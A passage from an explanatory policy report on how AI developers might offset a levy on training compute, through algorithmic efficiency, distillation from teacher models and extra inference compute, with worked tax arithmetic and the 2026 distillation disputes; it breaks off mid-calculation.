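Another scale-dependent gain came from balancing model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Following the older advice wastes a larger share of compute as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of new training runs.

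They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else a 2.6-fold gain, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, and the Transformer switch alone for 72%.

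The total is 2.1 times a year, well below most of the central estimates in the table above. Someone who never used more than about 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about a factor of 20 from a decade of better algorithms, less than the factor of 32 that the researchers attribute to better chips over ten years.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example at the start is about 2,400 times as large. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type already several years old. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves have to hold over about five more factors of ten to reach 2023's models.

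Small errors in the curves then become very large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two values of b by 25%, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have put far more effort into learning how to scale Transformers.

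Cunningham and colleagues treat the study as conclusive evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large runs. Epoch AI is more cautious because capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent algorithms. The study cannot rule out that explanation, since it included no experiments with data or reinforcement learning and covered methods only up to 2023. It provides good evidence that the biggest change in architecture mattered more at scale, but much less evidence about the methods developers are working on now.

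Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. As mixture-of-experts Transformers get larger, their efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but compared with ordinary Transformers the gain stays at a factor of 2. A company that halves its compute because of a levy would still train a Transformer, not an LSTM, and it can catch up by finding a new method that doubles efficiency at its smaller scale. The history of the LSTM is relevant only as a hint of how hard such methods may be to find.

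### If compute stays scarce

The hopeful and pessimistic views for developers differ in which of two formulas they use, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute.

Suppose capability equals A × T, where T is the amount of training compute and A is the capability gained from each unit of it. A developer with A = 200 and T = 100 has a capability of 20,000. If a levy makes the developer halve T, capability falls to 10,000, but doubling A to 400 restores it.

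Now suppose that capability is min(A, T) × T, the extreme alternative mentioned earlier. With the same starting values, algorithms are already better than the developer's compute can exploit, and capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000. Halving T to 50 cuts capability to a quarter of that, 50 × 50, or 2,500. Raising A to 400 or even 4,000 does not change this result, so the developer can recover the lost capability only by adding compute.

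Neither formula fits perfectly. Refinements to the Transformer helped about equally at every scale tested, which fits the first formula. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer fits the second better, although it helped even in quite small runs.

However, the past may be a poor guide. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers found methods for large training runs because they were planning large runs, and that a lasting shortage of compute could redirect research towards methods for small ones. Developers could not have used or tested methods that needed impractically large runs.

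Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would similarly lead developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and to use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A tax that covered reinforcement learning would remove the first incentive but strengthen the second.

There is also some evidence against a rapid shift to methods that work in small training runs. Academic researchers have always been short of compute, which gave them a strong reason to look for such methods. Yet the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 at small scale. AI companies might find larger gains, since they could put far more money and people into the search than universities have. But the academic record suggests that a strong incentive is not enough to produce these methods quickly.

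### Computation as an input to research

Finding better methods takes computation too. If a levy made experiments expensive, it could slow the very progress that developers need to offset it.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how many FLOP each one's original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. The original Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of the nine still required many chips at once.

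Barnett then asked how many innovations a compute cap would have allowed. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s, which were leading AI chips in 2023. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A levy would have been even less of an obstacle to those discoveries. At the hypothetical rate of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the tax would have been $40 for the Transformer experiments and about $620 for FlashAttention's. But among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and incur $1 million in tax.

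These figures leave out most of the cost of research. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in successful papers, but AI companies also pay for failed ideas and for the later tests that show a method still works in large models. This is why a single discovery can be cheap even though OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on its final training runs. But if compute cost more, researchers could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so they have used more compute in the past than they strictly needed.

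### How much slower research would go

The two elasticities of substitution that Whitfill and Wu estimated, 2.58 and roughly zero, give opposite answers on whether people can replace experiments. For a moderate levy, the disagreement matters less than it seems. Suppose that experimental compute K and staff L each start at 1 and have equal weight, and that the research effort they produce is

[½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

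where ρ = 1 − 1/σ and σ is the elasticity. Economists use this formula widely, and Whitfill and Wu's model rests on it. If a levy leads a company to halve its experiments and keep the same staff, research effort falls to 73% of its former level with σ = 2.58. With σ around 0.7, an estimate for labour and machinery in US manufacturing, it falls to 69%. Only when σ is close to zero does it fall by the full half.

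If efficiency had been growing 3.5-fold a year and its growth rate falls in proportion to research effort, it would now grow about 2.5-fold a year in the first case and 1.9-fold in the last. Offsetting a halving of training compute would then take 9 to 13 months instead of 7. With an elasticity of 2.58, hiring would make up more of the lost time.

In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, the number of nearly full-size experiments a company can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. A levy that halved both would therefore not slow research. If the levy covered only final runs, companies would train smaller models while their experiments remained untaxed. They could then run more nearly full-size experiments, and research would speed up.

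This assumes that a method found in smaller models is as valuable as one found in larger ones. Scale dependence puts that in doubt, because some methods look useless until someone tries them in a large run. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) describes work by Josephson's group at the University of Chicago, which sorted known advances by whether they help in small models and tested several on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times, although one of them was FlashAttention, whose savings would not reduce a tax on FLOP. The Transformer, by contrast, gave a gain of 10 to 50 times in large models. Josephson estimates that advances like the Transformer, whose benefits depend on the amount of compute used, account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

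That percentage depends mostly on the Transformer and methods derived from it, since the group found almost no other large compute-dependent advances. The group also classified methods from published papers rather than testing each one at several sizes, and this judgement can be hard. For example, multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs but produced no training gain in the group's experiment. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on models too small for memory to be a problem, so its value became clear only later.

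Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute bottlenecks rarely hold research back for long. When algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same chips. They may also be able to predict how a method will behave in large models from a series of small ones. Over the ten years before the essay, algorithmic progress did not slow down, even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments close to that size.

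Josephson replies that leading companies' "small" experiments have also grown. They now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to spot a compute-dependent method without a full-size run. Both arguments suggest that experiments somewhat below the largest size are enough for most research. A levy that exempts small runs would leave many of these experiments untaxed, while a levy on all research compute would raise their cost at every size.

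### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do part of this research. They write code, propose changes to training methods and run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI models that write code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. These models use inference compute, which a levy on training would not cover. The levy would make inference cheaper relative to training, giving companies a further reason to spend more on automated research.

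How much this helps depends on what AI researchers can find without more training compute or experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report on a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

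If better models made research faster, and faster research made models better still, efficiency could keep accelerating with no additional compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimated that the increase per point up to spring 2026 was at most 9%, based on reports from Anthropic staff that AI had made them four times as productive. They thought that figure was probably too high, but that the effect was growing.

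The same loop can also strengthen a levy's effect. If a developer's effective compute halves, its model scores about 4.5 points lower than it otherwise would. If each point raises researchers' productivity by 9%, its researchers would be nearly a third less productive than with the better model, which would slow their search for ways to catch up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could sustain itself with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute for running AI models. In his model, this requires AI to take over more kinds of research tasks and to do each task with less compute, both at a fast enough rate. Otherwise research stalls, either because some tasks still need people or because the available chips cannot run enough AI researchers. He drew 200,000 sets of plausible parameter values from published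 estimates, and progress sustained itself in 49% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

The efficiency condition was usually the harder one to meet. In his central estimate, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 that self-sustaining progress requires. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model.

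Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of training compute and experimental compute, both of which a levy on training and research would make more expensive. Its results therefore apply best to a narrow levy, under which companies could still run their experiments and AI researchers untaxed. If efficiency then began to grow a hundredfold a year, companies could offset a halving of their training compute in less than two months.

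## Smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones

A developer can also save training compute through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model that already exists. Training the student usually takes far fewer FLOP than training the teacher did, so a tax that counts only the student's training run leaves out most of the compute used to produce it.

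### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model takes the start of a sentence, computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. In ordinary pre-training, the target is the token that actually came next, so from "the cat sat on the mat" the model learns only that "mat" was right. When a larger "teacher" model supplies the target, it might give "mat" a probability of 90%, "sofa" 9% and "moon" 1%. The smaller "student" model then also learns that "sofa" would have been reasonable and "moon" odd.

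A setting called the temperature, τ (tau), controls how much the small probabilities count. The software divides each logit z by τ before converting it:

p(a) = exp(z_a ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of exp(z_b ÷ τ) over all tokens b)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. At τ = 2 the three in the example become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the less likely tokens have more influence. If p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's, both at the same temperature, the distillation loss for each token is

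distillation loss = −τ² × (sum of p_T(a) × ln p_S(a) over all tokens a)

This is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The factor τ² keeps the adjustments to the student's weights at a similar size when the temperature changes. Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one:

student loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, got their best students at a temperature of 1, and found that pure distillation (λ = 1) did about as well as the best mixture.

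A simpler variant uses only text generated by the teacher. The student learns less from each token, because the text shows which token the teacher picked but not how likely the others were. Outsiders usually have to use this variant because paid AI services do not reveal the information the original method needs, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He prefers to call this variant synthetic data, but most people now call both methods distillation.

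Large companies routinely distil their own models. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Distilling a rival's model through its paid service is more contentious, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

### How much compute it saves

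An early success was DistilBERT, which was trained on the outputs of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute as training BERT, according to Epoch AI. Only developers who already had BERT saved compute, because training both models took 103% of what BERT alone had needed.

The saving is harder to estimate for recent models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a factor of six. Another piece of evidence is that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini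 only about 56% of the time.

Compute savings on a single skill can be much larger. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, these models matched others with more than a hundred times their pre-training compute. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the saving was only several-fold. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI lists, along with those for AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

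| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores 86% as high as its teacher on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME, so testing it only on the easier MATH problems would badly overestimate how much it had learned. Epoch AI adds that developers may tune distilled models to particular tests, and that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

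The distillation itself took little computation. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, one pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1. At the hypothetical rate of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the tax would be about $800. But the student had already had its own full pre-training run, which a levy would tax as usual.

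### When ordinary training is better

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured what distillation can do in pre-training. Their students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The student's loss closely followed this pattern:

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher improves relative to what the student could learn by itself. A better teacher therefore helps at first, but eventually the rise in g outweighs the fall in the teacher's loss and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

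The computation has three parts. With N_T and D_T for the teacher's parameters and training tokens, a simplified version of the researchers' formula is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term covers training the student, the second covers using the teacher to calculate probabilities for the student's text, and the third covers training the teacher.

If the teacher already exists, distilling gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point ordinary training catches up. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues point out that it would be strange if spending part of the compute on a second model gave a better result than spending all of it on training the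 first one directly. Training a teacher can be worthwhile only if it has several students or some other use, such as serving customers.

Newer experiments suggest that the teacher need not be very strong. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. With the right mixture of the two losses, distillation could improve on ordinary pre-training even when the teacher was smaller than the student or had trained on fewer tokens. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a similar result by Lu and Liu, who found that the gains levelled off or reversed as teachers got stronger. If this holds for much larger models, a developer could use a teacher small enough to fall below a levy's exemption threshold. This could make the student's training more efficient, but the teacher would have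 no frontier capabilities to pass on.

### Who pays for the teacher

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10²⁶ FLOP and then ten student models with 10²⁴ FLOP each. The table shows the tax it would owe at one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the compute used to run the teacher to produce outputs for the students.

| What the levy reaches | Taxed FLOP | Tax | Tax per student |
|---|---|---|---|
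| Every run | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $110 million | $11 million |
| Only runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ | $100 million | $10 million |
| Every run, but the teacher predates the levy or is outside its reach | 10²⁵ | $10 million | $1 million |
| Only runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, with the same untaxed teacher | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The threshold exempts all ten students but saves the company only 9% of its tax, because the teacher accounts for nearly all of the computation. Moving the teacher outside the levy saves 91%. Training more students lowers the tax per student but does not eliminate it. With a hundred students and every run taxed, the tax would be $2 million per student.

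Whether the company gains from distilling depends on what it would have done otherwise. This example assumes that training an equally good small model in the ordinary way takes five times as much compute as training a student, in line with Epoch AI's several-fold estimate. Ten ordinarily trained models would incur $50 million in tax, compared with $110 million for the teacher and ten students. The company would have to train 25 students to break even on tax alone. A company that would train the teacher anyway to sell access to it, or whose teacher is untaxed, saves $4 million in tax on every student.

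Running the teacher for its students can also take a lot of compute. Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion active parameters, and each student has 20 billion and trains on 8.3 trillion tokens. Calculating the teacher's probabilities for all of that text takes 2 × 10¹² × 8.3 × 10¹², or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 17 times as much as training one student. The company could store the results and use them for all ten students. If it used different text for each student, these calculations would take more compute than training the teacher did. Taxing them would push developers towards smaller teachers or towards generated text, since generating 100 billion tokens with this teacher takes only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

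Counting only the compute used to train a student model can understate the compute behind it. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth, and later reportedly discussed dropping its plan to release Behemoth openly. A tax only on the training of released models would miss a teacher model kept in-house. Microsoft used text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o to train phi-4. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, an unusually high share. Even a count that included this compute would leave out the training of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates at around 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

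When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer pays for it only through the price of its outputs. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million. If the teacher's owner raised its prices by 20% to recover the tax, the student's developer would pay an extra $200,000, compared with $100 million in tax if it trained such a teacher itself. The government still collects the tax on the teacher from its owner. It would lose that revenue only if it could not tax the owner and the law did not assign part of the teacher's compute to the student.

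### The disputes of 2026

Developers short of compute already have a strong reason to train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Lambert calls this practice, known as distillation, a shortcut to more compute, because a developer can buy outputs as it needs them without acquiring a large cluster of chips. The debate over how much developers do this centres on Chinese companies, which have limited access to advanced chips.

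In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said that they had targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and software tool use. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns that month, according to Lawfare. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Reuters, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Nobody has independently verified these counts, according to the think tank SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

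On September 8, three US security agencies made broader accusations. They named these four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million left out the cost of distilled data, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said American companies distil models too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

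In July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded to a White House adviser's claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He said Fable had become public only 15 days before Kimi K3 came out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A gap that short makes it very unlikely that Fable's outputs shaped most of Kimi K3's training. Moonshot could still have used them late in training, since useful distillation can take only a few billion tokens and, according to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. The short gap also has no bearing on the accusations about earlier Claude models.

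Some of this practice is publicly documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

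Estimates of how much capability distillation transfers vary widely. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks distillation gives a real boost but is unlikely to be the primary factor. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. For comparison, one stage of Olmo 3's post-training used a dataset of 20 billion tokens.

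The volumes suggest that Toner and Lambert are closer to the truth than the security agencies, because post-training data on this scale cannot replace pre-training or a company's own reinforcement learning. But volume is only a rough measure of how much the data helped. A firm answer would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese companies could do. Test scores cannot settle the question either, because, as SCSP warns, they do not separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering. SCSP gives Fable 5 a score of 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Kimi K3 a score of 158, a difference of about four months at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

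### Dependence on large teachers

Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to replace with a larger model's outputs. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and Lambert notes that another model's attempts cannot substitute for them. A developer at the AI company Zyphra similarly argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. A levy that covered reinforcement learning would therefore still tax an important part of the smaller model's development.

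The teacher's owner can also restrict access. Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, probably in part to prevent distillation, according to Interconnects. Companies could reserve their best models for their own staff or for selected customers. The US agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

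A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good internal distillation from Opus. But the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation from outside models could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make breakthroughs.

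How long an untaxed teacher remains useful depends on why it is untaxed. A model trained before the levy took effect will not improve. If the best models kept gaining 14 points a year, it would be 28 points behind after two years, and students that relied on it would fall behind as well. A developer outside the levy can keep training better teachers and sell their outputs to everyone else. If every developer able to train large teachers paid the levy and trained smaller models as a result, distillation could not make up the difference, because all students would learn from weaker models.

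## More compute at the time of use

A developer left with a weaker model by a levy can still get better answers from it by using more computation for each request. Researchers call this inference scaling, and a levy on training compute doesn't tax it. Companies adopted it without any such tax, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, so there is direct evidence on how far extra inference can replace training.

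### Ways to spend compute on a task

The simplest way to use more compute when running a model is to let it reason for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it split up a hard problem, notice mistakes and try another approach. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 40 times as much computation as writing a direct answer of 500 tokens.

A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

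1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 300 give a 95% chance. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance, it takes about 30,000 attempts to reach 95%.

A correct answer among many attempts is of little use unless the software can identify it. An automatic checker can do this for a formal proof or a computer program with good tests. Without a checker, the software can take a vote and return the most common answer, but this fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Voting also ignores good partial work in attempts that went wrong, as *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out. Some systems therefore put all the attempts into a new prompt and ask the model for a combined answer.

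On tasks with a score instead of a right answer, the developer keeps the best attempt. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores about μ + σ × √(2 ln N) on average when N is large. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. Returns fall quickly, as the best of 10 attempts is typically 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2.

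In search, a second model scores partial solutions step by step, and the software extends only the promising ones. Snell, Lee and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) that easy questions gained more from revising one answer repeatedly, while hard ones also needed several fresh starts. Choosing the mix of revisions and fresh starts by difficulty could beat ordinary best-of-N sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

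Models can also work in teams. Wang and colleagues gave agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up chip software, writing formal proofs and attacking a web browser. All the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that size. OpenAI has used far larger groups. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow.

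### Which tasks gain most

Extra inference helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack on a computer system. It helps little where feedback is weak or absent, according to *More compute, more capability*, a summary of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with unusually large token budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer. The table shows how much the average score rose compared with the usual budget.

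| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

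The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the comparison starts from their usual budgets, which are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the budget grew more than 600-fold and the score barely changed.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each submission was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates the gain for a customer with a new question, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. The customer has no answer key and has to rely on the model's choice of answer.

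Agents also need more tokens for longer tasks. In software and cybersecurity, the only areas it tested, AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. When AISI raised the token limit for cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from about 2 hours to 14.

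### Measured exchange rates

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed ways to trade between training compute and inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports their rule of thumb that a technique could cut training compute by a factor of 10 in exchange for increasing inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of 10. When checking the answers takes little compute, repeated sampling could cut training compute by up to a factor of 1,000 in exchange for a millionfold increase in inference compute.

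Snell and colleagues then compared a small model given extra inference compute with a model 14 times larger, using competition mathematics questions and keeping total compute equal. The small model often did better on easy and medium questions, but extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that training and inference compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

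The result also depended on how much people would use the model. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in pre-training, the small model can spend

M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

times as much inference before it costs as many FLOP. With M = 14, that is 258 times for a lightly used model (R = 0.16) but only 16 times for a heavily used one (R = 22). A 100% tax on training would double the second term, raising the affordable amounts to 502 and 18 times. So the tax strongly favours extra inference for a model that will do a limited amount of work, such as research inside the company, and hardly changes the choice for a mass-market chatbot.

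*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, groups public test results by the models' estimated training compute. To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and the best trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. The paper describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but its token counts give a factor of 14.

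Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because larger models use more FLOP per token. If the model with ten times the training compute is about three times as large, as the Chinchilla rule implies, each of its tokens takes three times as much compute, and the weaker model would need only about 4.5 times the inference compute. The training figures are estimates for most closed models, and the models in each group differ in age and method, so the true rate could lie well outside this range.

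Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) estimates that ten times more inference gives the same benefit as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. At that rate, a developer that cut pre-training by a factor of 10 would need between 10 and about 125 times more inference to compensate. His earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggested counting each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, which implies about 27 times more inference for the same cut.

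Rates also differ by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained five times as much from additional reasoning as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) shows that a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on the mathematics test MATH-500 if it uses the right search method. The best method depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem.

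Wang and colleagues plotted scores against cost in dollars. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical proof, eight teams of ten Qwen agents scored 52.0, while five agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6-sol scored 47.9 at the same cost. The Qwen teams scored higher on four of the eight tasks compared. GPT-5.6-sol's scores varied little from run to run, so extra runs did not help much. But the researchers priced Qwen by chip time and GPT-5.6-sol by OpenAI's charge per token, which may include a profit, so equal cost may not mean equal compute.

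GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77% at its high reasoning setting, according to Epoch AI. This widely cited comparison does not give an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because the 29-point gain reflects both o1's extra reinforcement learning and its additional inference. Epoch AI is also not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such studies, warns against using any of these results as a general conversion factor. A developer would have to measure the factor for its own models and tasks.

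### A tax on training alone

A simple example shows what such a rate would mean for a levy. Suppose capability depends on T × I, where T is training compute and I is inference compute per task, so doubling one and halving the other leaves capability unchanged. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the same assumption. Epoch AI proves in its essay on allocating compute that a developer then minimizes its costs by spending equal amounts on training and inference. Suppose it spends 1 unit on each.

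The arithmetic matches the earlier worked example, with inference in place of research. Under a 100% tax on training, the cheapest way to keep T × I at 1 is to make 2T equal to I, which gives

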